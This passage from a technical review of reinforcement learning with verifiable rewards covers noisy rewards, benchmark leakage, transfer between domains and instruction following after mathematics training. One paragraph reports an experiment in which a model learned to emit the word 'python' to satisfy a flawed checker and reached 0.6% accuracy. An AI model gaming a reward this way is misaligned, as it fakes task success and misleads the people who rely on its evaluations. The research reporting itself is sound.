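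Zhu and Kang's paper partly replied to earlier claims that models learn almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones. They rechecked the data behind one such claim and found that 16.4% of the supposedly wrong answers were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had missed an equivalent form. After they removed the correct answers, training on wrong answers did about as well as rewarding the model just for putting its answer in a box. When half the answers were wrong, five algorithms meant to make training more robust still scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO on clean data.

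Gupta and Joshi attribute most of the disagreement to the type of error, because random reversals largely cancel out while wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes keep reinforcing them. This does not explain every result. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) also used the models' own mistakes, but Qwen models still improved in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the answers wrong. Llama models did worse once at least 50% were wrong. Part of the difference may come from what each result is compared with, since a model can improve substantially on its starting score and still finish several points behind one trained on clean data.

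Rahman and colleagues found that the less tolerant models tended to memorise. Given only eight mathematics problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its maximum reward after 55 steps and gained 10.8 points on MATH500, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 29.7. After that, neither improved by more than 1.5 points on the test. Llama's reasoning often failed to support its correct answers, and its reward rose almost as fast with wrong reference answers as with right ones. In Zhu and Kang's experiment, the average reward was 149% higher on wrong answers than on correct ones, because the model already tended to make those mistakes.

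The most damaging errors are those a model can learn to trigger. In an experiment by Egashira and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python". Accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with an accurate checker. The error rate at the start of training predicts this damage poorly, because the model produces the trigger more often as training goes on.

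### Leaked tests and random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were correct. Gupta and Joshi note that Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and that Qwen's gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

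*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributed Qwen's gains to leaked test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that could not have leaked, only correct rewards gave stable gains. The Qwen base models also scored much lower when the prompt used the official chat format, so their starting scores were probably too low, and some of the apparent gain in reasoning may have come from learning the format.

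It is still unclear how random rewards can improve a model. Shao, Li and colleagues thought that clipping strengthens habits the model already has, such as working through a problem in code. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that the training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to recalling stored answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. Its researchers believed their training problems did not overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's training data, but the test problems could still have leaked.

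Leakage is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), researchers trained an OLMo 2 model with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens, so there were no problems to learn from. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern. The researchers suggest that the instruction brings out a skill the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to strengthen it. Leaked answers and the strengthening of existing skills could both have contributed to Qwen's gains on MATH500.

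Leaked test problems can make a narrow gain look general. Suppose 40% of a benchmark's problems have leaked, and training raises accuracy on them from 50% to 90% by making recall more reliable. On the other 60%, accuracy rises only from 40% to 42%. The overall score goes from 44% to 61%, which looks like a large improvement in reasoning. If several benchmarks contain leaked problems, their scores will rise together, which will look like transfer.

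This leakage affects much of the evidence about RLVR. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. BroRL's gain in mathematics came almost entirely from AIME 2024, and its model descends from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. That doesn't show that leakage caused the gain, but a newer contest would have been a safer test.

Test problems can also leak through reinforcement learning itself, and many developers do not publish the problems they train on. In *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that a model's answers become more alike on problems it has trained on than on new ones. Their test samples several answers to a problem and measures how closely the most similar ones match. Across eight models, it ranked a randomly chosen training problem as more familiar than a randomly chosen new one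 70% of the time on average, which is too unreliable to establish whether a particular problem leaked. For the publicly released models, the new problems also came mostly from contests and other difficult collections, so differences in difficulty may have improved the test's results.

When a model has already had a lot of RL, leaked test problems can hide further progress rather than exaggerate it. If QwQ-32B had already been trained on some benchmark problems, its starting scores would have been too high, leaving less room for INTELLECT-2 to improve on them. Tests written after the starting model's release avoid this problem.

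## Gains in mathematics tested on other tasks

INTELLECT-2's training reward rose, but its scores on other tests improved little. Several teams have measured transfer directly by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on others. Mathematics training usually helps with programming. On other tasks it helps some models and harms others, and the training data alone does not determine which.

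The controlled experiments started from base, distilled or instruction-tuned models, none of which had been through a long RLVR stage, so they show what a first round of narrow training does. How far the results apply to a second round depends on why transfer succeeds or fails.

### Training in one domain

*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 published models with their starting models on 16 benchmarks in mathematics, code and "knowledge-intensive reasoning", which included law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.9 percentage points in the domains a model was trained on and fell by 3.2 points in the others. Models trained only on mathematics gained 2.2 points in mathematics and 4.8 in code. Models trained on mathematics, code or both lost 0.3 points on the knowledge-intensive tasks.

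Individual results varied widely around these averages. Changes outside the training domain ranged from −27.9 to +24.3 points, and eight of the 18 models scored lower even in their own domain. Some of the largest changes probably have little to do with reasoning. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the starting point for one code-trained model, scored 11% on the grade-school problems of GSM8K but 50% on the much harder MATH500, so the checker probably could not parse many of its GSM8K answers. After training on code, it scored 80% on GSM8K, and the comparison counts this gain as transfer from code to mathematics.

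In this comparison, gains from any other training between the two models are also counted as gains from reinforcement learning. Nvidia's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B is listed as a model trained on instruction following, but it scored 56.2% on AIME 2024, compared with 2.9% for its starting model. Training on instruction following is very unlikely to have produced that gain, so other stages of training probably account for most of it.

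Hu and colleagues avoided most of these problems with a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the model that ProRL started from, each with GRPO on 40,000 problems from a single domain.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Mathematics training | Code training | Knowledge training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 74.7 | 78.9 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| MATH500 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
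| LiveCodeBench | 17.5 | 20.3 | 15.8 | 18.3 |
| MBPP (short Python problems) | 47.4 | 51.4 | 54.0 | 49.3 |
| LegalBench (law) | 58.6 | 58.5 | 59.1 | 58.4 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | 44.7 | 47.2 | 41.4 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 26.1 | 23.3 | 22.2 | 22.1 |

Training on mathematics improved performance on code, but training on code improved mathematics only a little. Performance in law hardly changed in any of the runs. Performance in finance fell in all three, most of all after training on knowledge problems, so the loss can't be due only to a mismatch between mathematical and financial reasoning. Something common to all three runs, such as a change in how the model writes its answers, may have contributed.

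Hu and colleagues think that gains transfer between domains that call for similar reasoning. They had GPT-4o label the steps in written solutions with categories such as planning, calculation and checking, then compared the mix of steps in each domain. On a scale where zero means identical, mathematics and code differed by 0.18, mathematics and knowledge tasks by 0.29, and code and knowledge tasks by 0.69. But similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't by itself explain why training on knowledge problems significantly improved mathematics while training on mathematics made the model worse at the knowledge tasks.

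The team also continued mathematics training for a second pass through the data, which is the part of the study most relevant to further training.

| Training steps | Change in mathematics | Change in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | +1.7 | −0.3 |
| 600 (one pass) | +4.5 | −0.9 |
| 1,200 (two passes) | +4.7 | −1.5 |

The second pass barely improved the mathematics scores, but the losses on other tasks kept growing. This trend is more reliable than the absolute changes, because the team may not have graded this run and the main run in the same way. On MATH500, the published scores for this run are more than 11 points below the starting model's, while the main run scored three points above the starting model.

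The direction of transfer also depended on the starting model. When Hu and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its scores in other domains rose by 1.4 points. They describe poor transfer as consistent across starting models because the gap between gains in mathematics and gains in other domains was about the same, at five points. But whether scores in other domains rise slightly or fall still matters to someone using the model.

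### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

The training method also matters. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. They trained one with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and the other with SFT on correct solutions to the same problems, written by the larger Qwen3-32B in its long reasoning mode.

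| Average over four tests | Base model | SFT | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Code, science, medicine and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Conversation, common sense, instructions and fact-checking | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

The 51.0 is the average of the four published scores, although the paper gives the average as 60.0. About two thirds of the gain to 51.0 comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7%. Cheng and colleagues measured 54.3% for the same base model on the same test, so the low score probably reflects the format of its answers. RLVR still transferred much better than SFT when ACPBench is excluded, raising the average from 36.6 to 46.2, while SFT raised it only to 37.5.

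Huan and colleagues found the same advantage for reinforcement learning in a survey of more than 20 published models. They measured it with a transferability index:

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The sign of the index is informative, but its size can mislead. A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the starting score, so the rise on ACPBench counts as a gain of 511% because the starting score was so low. A second SFT model, trained on solutions written without long reasoning, got an index of 742 on the other reasoning tests, while the RLVR model got 80. The SFT model's index was so high partly because the model had improved so little in mathematics.

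Huan and colleagues attribute RLVR's advantage to training on answers the model itself produced (on-policy data). RLVR changes the probabilities of text the model already produces, whereas SFT trains it to imitate another model's text. To test this explanation, they reduced each layer's activations to two dimensions and measured how far training moved their average. On mathematics, it moved 8.5 units with RLVR and 19.2 with SFT.

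However, the two distances were almost the same, at 36.9 and 38.2, on the tests of conversation, common sense, instructions and fact-checking. RLVR gained 7.5 points on those tests and SFT lost 24.6, so this measure of drift does not explain the difference. Some of the SFT model's losses also look like a failure to answer in a usable form. It scored 2.3% on HaluEval, a yes-or-no test of whether an answer contains false information, where guessing would score far higher. The experiment is good evidence that RLVR does less damage than SFT, but weaker evidence about why.

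### The same problems with two starting models

Cheng and colleagues also tested the two models from their coverage experiments, Qwen3-14B-Base and the instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT, on tasks outside mathematics. Both had trained on mathematics problems from the same source as Huan and colleagues' model.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
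| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling a named tool) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 60.2 |

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on eight of 14 tests outside mathematics, which is about what one would expect if the effects on the two models were unrelated. Knowing that a developer used these problems is therefore little help in predicting whether performance on a given task will rise or fall.

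Some of the changes are small enough to be noise. The published ToolUse scores are all consistent with a test of 97 questions, which makes the standard error of each change about five points by Wang's rule. Neither model's change is significant, but the 17.5-point gap between the two changes is about 2.5 times its own standard error.

Individual answers show that a score can fall because a model does not stop after a correct response or because it makes an error of judgement. When a ToolUse prompt asked for five facts about axolotls, Qwen's base model made a single correct call to the tool. After mathematics training, the model made the same call, then invented a further exchange with the tool and repeated the call, so the answer failed. On HaluEval, the trained model accepted the claim that the magazine *First for Women* was older than *Arthur's Magazine*, although the prompt gave the latter's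 dates as 1844–1846. The base model had rejected the claim.

Cheng and colleagues' results for Qwen partly conflict with those of Huan and colleagues. Huan and colleagues' model improved on HaluEval from 35.7% to 40.7%, while Cheng and colleagues' model fell from 35.8% to 29.1%. Instruction following also held up in one experiment and declined in the other. The HaluEval starting scores are nearly identical, so differences in how the teams ran the test are unlikely to explain the conflict. The training runs differed a lot in strength, with Huan and colleagues' model reaching 55.7% on AIME 2024 and Cheng and colleagues' model 33.1%. But the model that improved more in mathematics also did better on HaluEval, so too much mathematics training does not explain the conflict. Details of the two training recipes probably matter, but neither team varied them.

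Three differences account for much of the wider disagreement between studies. The first is the starting model, since a base model can gain on many tests just by learning to finish an answer in the expected form, while an instruction-tuned model has less to gain that way. Studies also average different tests, and one test, such as ACPBench or FinBench, can dominate the average. The third difference is the comparison, because Huan and colleagues judge RLVR mainly against SFT, which is a weak baseline. Cheng and colleagues found that SFT on the same kind of data made Gemma worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics and Qwen worse on ten, although they used a learning rate 50 times as high for SFT as for RLVR.

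### Agents trained in one environment

Mathematics problems take one answer, whereas an agent acts, reads the result and acts again. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between four simulated, text-based environments for agents. The agent does household tasks in ALFWorld, finds products in an online shop in WebShop, pushes a box to a target in Sokoban, and carries out laboratory experiments in SciWorld.

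They started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld. For the main comparison, they gave it an SFT warm-up on examples from every environment except Sokoban. They then trained each copy with GRPO for 150 steps in one environment and tested it in all four. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The bold rates are for the training environment and are calculated from the reported gains.

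| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | **82.5** | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | **67.0** | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | **49.8** | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | **38.2** |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell, even on similar tasks. ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve moving objects around a building, but training in ALFWorld lowered the SciWorld score more than training in Sokoban did.

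Liu and colleagues noticed that the two environments that did the least harm, SciWorld and Sokoban, require long plans and show the agent a lot of text at each step. Four environments are too few to establish a pattern, so they tested the effect of extra text directly. In half of the training episodes, they added irrelevant details to what the agent read, such as the colour of a wall. Average success in the other environments rose by 6% to 43% in relative terms, but in 14 of 15 cases it was still below the starting model's.

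Another version of the experiment included a second round of reinforcement learning on a very small scale. Instead of the SFT warm-up, the team gave the original model 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, which raised its success rate there from near zero to 34.4%. A further 150 steps in Sokoban lowered that rate to 15.0%, erasing more than half of the gain. With the SFT warm-up, the same Sokoban training lowered the WebShop score only from 38.3% to 34.0%, so the way a model first learns a skill seems to affect how well the skill survives later training. However, the warm-up left out Sokoban, and performance there fell more after training in other environments than it did without the warm-up.

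### How training could remove a needed strategy

Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results with a simplified account in which a language model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. RLVR makes the model more likely to use strategies that solve the training problems. Because the model responds to similar problems in similar ways, it also becomes more likely to use these strategies on problems it has not trained on, whether or not they work there.

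For one training problem and one new problem, the model's preferences change as follows:

P_after(z) ∝ P_before(z) × [Q_after(z) / Q_before(z)]^c

Here z is a strategy, P is the chance of choosing it on the new problem, and Q is the chance of choosing it on the training problem. The exponent c measures how much the two problems overlap in the model's internal features. If c is zero, training on one has no effect on the other. Each additional training problem adds another such factor.

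Suppose the training problem is an equation with so many possible solutions that only algebra will work, and the new problem is a seating puzzle that can be solved only by searching through the cases. At first, the model picks algebra and search equally often on the equation, and on the puzzle it picks algebra 60% of the time and search 40%. Assume it carries out either strategy perfectly and that c = 0.5.

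When training has raised the chance of choosing algebra on the equation to 90%, the ratio Q_after / Q_before is 1.8 for algebra and 0.2 for search. The square roots of these ratios are 1.34 and 0.45. On the puzzle, algebra has a weight of 0.6 × 1.34 = 0.80 and search has a weight of 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18. The chance of choosing search is 0.18 / (0.80 + 0.18), or 18%.

| Accuracy on the equation | Accuracy on the puzzle |
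|---|---|
| 50% | 40% |
| 90% | 18% |
| 99% | 6% |
| 99.9% | 2% |

The last step adds less than one point on the equation and cuts the remaining accuracy on the puzzle by two thirds. Hu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their second pass through the mathematics data, with hardly any gain in the training domain and further losses elsewhere. If the puzzle had needed algebra instead, the same training would have raised its accuracy from 60% to 98%, so the same set of problems can help with one task and harm performance on another.

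Cheng and colleagues also derive where this process ends. Let M be the set of strategies that work on the new problem and S the set that the training problems support most strongly, after weighting each problem by its overlap with the new one. The final chance of picking a strategy that works is

P_after(M) = P_before(S ∩ M) / P_before(S)

In the example, S contains only algebra and M contains only search. They don't overlap, so the final accuracy on the puzzle is zero.

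The formula also suggests another reason why SFT causes more forgetting. Suppose algebra and search both solved the equation. RLVR would reward both, S would contain both, and the model would still choose search on the puzzle 40% of the time. SFT on solutions from a teacher that always used algebra would remove search. This advantage of RLVR depends on a KL penalty, though a very weak one is enough. The theory predicts that without the penalty, RLVR also settles on whichever working strategy the model favoured at the start. Some popular recipes leave the penalty out.

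Real answers become less varied in the way the theory describes. One LiveCodeBench problem asks for the smallest difference between two numbers that are at least a given distance apart in a list. In 16 attempts, Qwen's base model used binary search eight times, compared pairs one by one six times and used a third method twice. After mathematics training, the model used binary search in all 16 attempts.

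The theory explains particular gains and losses less well. Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlap c or the set S for any real task, so the formula is compatible with either a rise or a fall and could not have predicted which one Gemma would have. The theory also assumes that the model's internal features stay fixed and that training does not change how well the model carries out a strategy on the new task. The failure on the axolotl prompt fits the theory poorly, because the model still chose the right tool call and then failed to stop.

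### Equations with strings of digits

Transfer can also fail when the new task needs exactly the strategy used in training. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained the instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to run functions backwards. Each problem gives an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another. The model has to find several different inputs that produce this output, without running the code.

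One function compares each digit with the next, and the last with the first, and returns the absolute differences. If the output is 22, the input must be two digits that differ by two, so 20, 31 and 42 are all correct answers. A model can derive such an answer by choosing one digit and working out the rest from the code. It can also enumerate, guessing whole strings and checking each one. Guessing soon succeeds here because 16 of the 100 two-digit strings work. For the output 222222, guessing is impractical because only 112 of the million possible strings work.

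Pang and Wang wrote 24 functions of this kind, each turning several inputs into the same output. They used 18 for training and kept six for testing. The training problems had outputs of four to six digits and asked for two answers. On the six unseen functions, with outputs of the same length, the trained model was right about 91% of the time and derived its answers in 85% of cases. It had therefore learned a sound method that also worked on new functions.

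The researchers then made the test problems harder in four ways:

- The problem asked for three to six answers instead of two.
- The output had six to ten digits.
- Both of these changes applied at once.
- The function was of a new type, whose output was one digit longer or shorter than its input.

Asking for more answers did little harm to accuracy, which stayed above 80%. On the other three sets, the model derived its answers less than half the time and mostly fell back on guessing whole strings, often until it ran out of tokens. Accuracy was 6% on the new type of function, the largest shift.

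The model's internal activations suggest that it stopped deriving because it chose a method too early. Before it had written any reasoning about the function, a simple classifier could use these activations to predict, better than chance, whether it would derive or enumerate. A lack of ability doesn't explain the change, because the model derived reliably on the easier problems. It also had not found a way to cheat the checker.

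### Why problems with one answer helped

Pang and Wang then replaced half of the training problems with ones that had a single answer. A typical function reversed the string and added one to every digit, so that 123 became 432. To undo it, the model subtracts one from each digit and reverses the result. These problems were no harder than the originals, and they were less like the tests, which all required several answers.

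| Results on the new type of function | Original training | With one-answer problems |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, main run | 6.0% | 25.2% |
| Share of answers derived, main run | 48.0% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy, average of three runs | 5.3% | 21.7% |
| Share of answers derived, average of three runs | 48.3% | 93.3% |

Accuracy on the original kind of problem stayed at 91 to 92%, so the difference between the two models did not show up there. Adding a second set of many-answer functions to the original training did not help, so more variety does not explain the improvement.

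The explanation that Pang and Wang give concerns which steps get credit. Let p be the model's chance of eventually answering correctly from a given point in its reasoning. They prove that the credit a step should receive equals the change it makes to that chance:

credit = p(after the step) − p(before the step)

GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, but averaged over large groups, its updates point in the same direction as if each step were credited for how much it raises the probability of a correct answer. Deriving a digit raises that probability much more than a failed guess does, because it rules out many strings at once instead of one. When many strings are correct, guesses succeed often enough for training to reinforce guessing as well. When the only correct answer is a single six-digit string, a blind guess succeeds once in a million attempts, so almost all of the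 reward goes to derivation.

Finding a solution requires log₂(number of possible strings / number of correct ones) bits of information, which is about 13 bits for the output 222222 and about 20 for a six-digit problem with one answer. The theory predicts that any change that makes the model gain more information per token will favour derivation. Two other changes also favoured derivation, one cutting the length limit from about 8,000 tokens to 5,000 and the other ruling out certain digits in certain positions. Neither gave as high an overall accuracy as the half-and-half mix.

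With one-answer problems in the mix, the share of derived answers almost doubled but accuracy more than quadrupled, so the model must have become better at carrying out derivations as well as attempting them more often. Even then, it derived 92% of its answers but was right only 25% of the time. A mix with three one-answer problems for every many-answer one led to the most derivation but lower accuracy, partly because the model made more arithmetic mistakes and sometimes gave too few answers.

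The main finding also rests on a single starting model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the basic task, and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model reached 97.8% within 20 steps, so neither was suitable for the experiment. With a different set of functions, one-answer problems again helped, but the original training failed less badly on the longer outputs and the requests for more answers.

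### What changes after a lot of mathematics training

A heavily RL-trained model has probably already made the easiest gains outside mathematics. Much of the gain that Qwen's base model made on CoQA must have come from learning to give a clean answer and stop, which QwQ-32B had learned long before Prime Intellect trained it further. Experiments that start from base models therefore probably overstate the positive transfer that a second round of RL would bring. The losses on other tasks may not shrink in the same way. In the example of the equation and the puzzle, they continue for as long as the updates do, even after the training problems are almost solved.

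Lost strategies, like rare solutions, would also be harder to recover in a second round of training, because few rollouts would contain them. A developer who adds new domains after a long mathematics stage may therefore need some worked examples to restart learning.

In the string experiment, the model's accuracy and reasoning both looked good on new problems of the familiar kind, and neither revealed that its method would fail on harder ones. Developers who judge a model by its scores on new competition problems could miss the same weakness if its training data includes years of contest mathematics. Pang and Wang's remedy was to add problems on which guessing almost never works, and these did not have to resemble the target task. Nobody has yet shown that this remedy works on a model whose way of solving problems is already established.

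Researchers could test the strategy explanation by comparing QwQ-32B with INTELLECT-2, which are both public and differ only in Prime Intellect's further training. They could classify the methods each model uses on the same planning, law and tool-use problems to see whether that training narrowed the range of methods.

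## Instruction following after training on mathematics alone

Mathematics training could easily make a model worse at following explicit constraints, because the reward depends only on the final answer and is the same whether or not the model follows them. INTELLECT-2's small IFEval drop can't establish whether this happens, but experiments on other models give clearer evidence. Fine-tuning on long written reasoning has lowered some models' IFEval scores by more than 20 points, while reinforcement learning on mathematics has usually reduced instruction following only slightly in instruction-tuned models. Reasoning before answering can also make a model follow instructions less well, even without further training.

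### MathIF

Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, introduced MathIF, a test of whether a model obeys constraints while it solves mathematics problems. They wrote 15 constraint templates of four kinds:

- length, such as at most N words
- wording, such as required or forbidden keywords, or an answer in a given language only
- format, such as a set number of bullet points, all lowercase letters or no commas
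- opening and ending, such as repeating the request first or closing with an exact phrase

The test has 420 items, which attach these constraints to problems from GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, OlympiadBench and two years of AIME. A third of the items have one constraint, a third have two and a third have three. With an invented problem, a three-constraint item would look like this:

> A shop sells 12 pens a day at $3 each. How much does it take in a week? Answer with at most 100 words. Do not use any commas. Finish your response with the exact phrase "Any other questions?"

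A program checks each constraint. Hard accuracy is the share of items on which the model obeys every constraint, and soft accuracy is the average share of constraints it obeys per item. An answer that gives $252 and ends correctly but contains a comma scores 0 for hard accuracy and 0.67 for soft accuracy. The test scores the mathematics separately.

Fu and colleagues tested 23 open reasoning models, including these:

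| Model | Hard accuracy | Problems correct, no constraints | Problems correct, with constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 50.7 | 71.4 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 43.8 | 72.6 | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 42.6 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| QwQ-32B | 40.2 | 71.0 | 68.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | 15.5 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 17.1 | 52.9 | 31.7 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.5 | 58.1 | 36.2 |

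Qwen3-14B had the highest score, and it still broke at least one constraint on half the items. QwQ-32B followed the constraints about as often as its distilled counterpart. The difference was 2.4 points, which is one standard error by Wang's rule. The constraints also lowered QwQ-32B's accuracy far less than its counterpart's. A long RLVR stage therefore doesn't have to leave a model unusually bad at following instructions, although Qwen trained QwQ-32B separately on instructions after that stage. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, which its developers trained by reinforcement learning straight from a base model, did much worse.

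DeepScaleR is the distilled 1.5B model after RLVR on mathematics. Its hard accuracy was 2.6 points lower than the distilled model's, a difference of about 1.4 standard errors. Two other 1.5B models, called L1, scored 19.8%. They had been trained with reinforcement learning to control how long they reason, so practice with length instructions may have helped them follow other kinds.

### Training Qwen2.5 on mathematics

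Fu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment on four base models with no earlier SFT or reinforcement learning. The problems came from DeepScaleR's data set. For SFT, they collected solutions from QwQ-32B and kept about 18,000 that were correct and no longer than 8,192 tokens. They ran reinforcement learning with GRPO, either after SFT or directly on the base model. Each cell in the table gives the change in MathIF hard accuracy, then the change in average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

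| Base model (initial hard accuracy) | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | GRPO only | GRPO with format reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (10.0) | −2.1 / +3.0 | −2.1 / +11.3 | −0.5 / +13.4 | +1.0 / +10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (16.0) | −8.1 / +9.5 | −8.3 / +19.2 | −5.5 / +14.8 | −1.4 / +11.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (9.3) | −1.4 / −4.5 | −2.1 / +5.8 | −1.0 / +6.0 | −1.7 / +5.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (9.8) | −1.7 / +8.4 | −1.2 / +20.0 | −1.9 / +11.9 | −1.9 / +12.0 |

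Fu and colleagues conclude that training for reasoning makes models worse at following instructions. Scores consistently fell, but only the drops for Qwen2.5-7B are clearly larger than the noise. GRPO alone lowered the other three models' scores by two to eight items out of 420.

The experiment is also weak evidence about models that follow instructions well, because none of these base models did so more than 16% of the time before training. Most of the trained models ended up near 8%, which may be roughly the score of a model that ignores the constraints and satisfies some by chance. That would explain why GRPO after SFT raised mathematics scores by 8 to 12 points but changed instruction following by at most three items.

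The format reward gave a model an extra 0.1 for marking off its reasoning from its answer. With this reward, Qwen2.5-7B kept 4 of the 5.5 instruction-following points it would otherwise have lost, but it scored 3.6 points lower in mathematics than with plain GRPO. The reward did not help the two Qwen2.5-Math models. Because the reward did not depend on meeting MathIF's constraints, the 7B model may have benefited from giving a cleaner answer or from changing less during training.

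### The cost of reasoning before answering

A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens between reading a constraint and giving its answer, which could make it less likely to follow the constraint even if training hadn't weakened its ability to follow instructions. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this effect by running the same models on the same prompts twice, once answering directly and once instructed to reason first. The prompts came from IFEval and from ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 instructions whose constraints can depend on one another.

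Li and colleagues found that reasoning lowered the IFEval scores of 13 out of 14 models and the ComplexBench scores of all 14. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 75.2% to 59.0% on IFEval. They did no training between the runs with and without reasoning, so forgetting can't have caused the drops.

The loss in instruction following was much smaller in models whose developers had trained them to reason. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% on IFEval, compared with 85.2% for DeepSeek-V3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.2% with its thinking mode on and 90.6% with it off. These comparisons are less controlled, because R1 also differs from V3 in its training.

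Li and colleagues read the answers that reasoning had changed. Reasoning helped with exact formats, such as valid JSON, and with unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when the model planned the content at length and then overlooked a simple word limit, or when it added seemingly helpful text, such as an English translation after an answer that had to be entirely in another language.

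#### Attention to the constraint

They also measured how much attention models paid to the constraints. When a language model generates a token, each attention head spreads weights that sum to one over the preceding tokens. Let C be the set of prompt tokens that state the constraints, and let aⱼ be the weight on token j, averaged over the heads in a layer. Constraint attention is then

α = (1/|C|) × Σ aⱼ, summed over the tokens j in C

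Li and colleagues averaged α over the tokens of the final answer and compared the two runs. The average was usually lower after reasoning. The drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had made the answer worse, especially in the early and middle layers.

Some of this drop comes simply from the longer context. If a model spread its attention evenly, adding 400 tokens of reasoning to a context of 200 would cut the weight on each constraint token by two thirds, whatever the reasoning contained. The difference between successes and failures is more informative, but it is a correlation, and the paper's layer-by-layer plots cover only two models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters.

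#### Four remedies

The team tried four ways of recovering the lost accuracy. The table shows two of the models.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, IFEval | Llama-3.1-70B, IFEval | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, ComplexBench | Llama-3.1-70B, ComplexBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 86.5 | 85.6 | 67.5 | 66.8 |
| Reasoning first | 79.5 | 77.3 | 66.0 | 60.2 |
| Reasoning, with corrected examples in the prompt | 87.4 | 44.5 | 66.9 | 66.8 |
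| Reasoning, then checking and revising | 87.6 | 84.3 | 65.5 | 61.9 |
| Model decides whether to reason | 81.9 | 77.3 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| Classifier decides whether to reason | 84.8 | 83.2 | 68.1 | 67.8 |

Examples in the prompt had erratic effects. Checking and revising helped 11 of the 14 models on IFEval but made ten of them worse on ComplexBench. The most dependable method was the classifier, a separate model trained to predict when reasoning would help. But it works largely by skipping the reasoning, so it doesn't help with a hard mathematics problem that has a word limit.

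### The distance between constraint and answer

If long reasoning weakens instruction following, longer reasoning should weaken it more. Fu and colleagues found that three models followed instructions steadily less often as their reasoning grew longer. But harder problems also produce longer reasoning, so difficulty may explain some of the drop. QwQ-32B obeyed the constraints on 60% of the GSM8K items but only 17% of the harder AIME items. On IFEval, Li and colleagues found almost no relationship between the length of the reasoning and the harm it did, with correlations from −0.18 to +0.15. The two most negative correlations came from the two distilled reasoning models they tested, which agrees weakly with Fu and colleagues' MathIF results.

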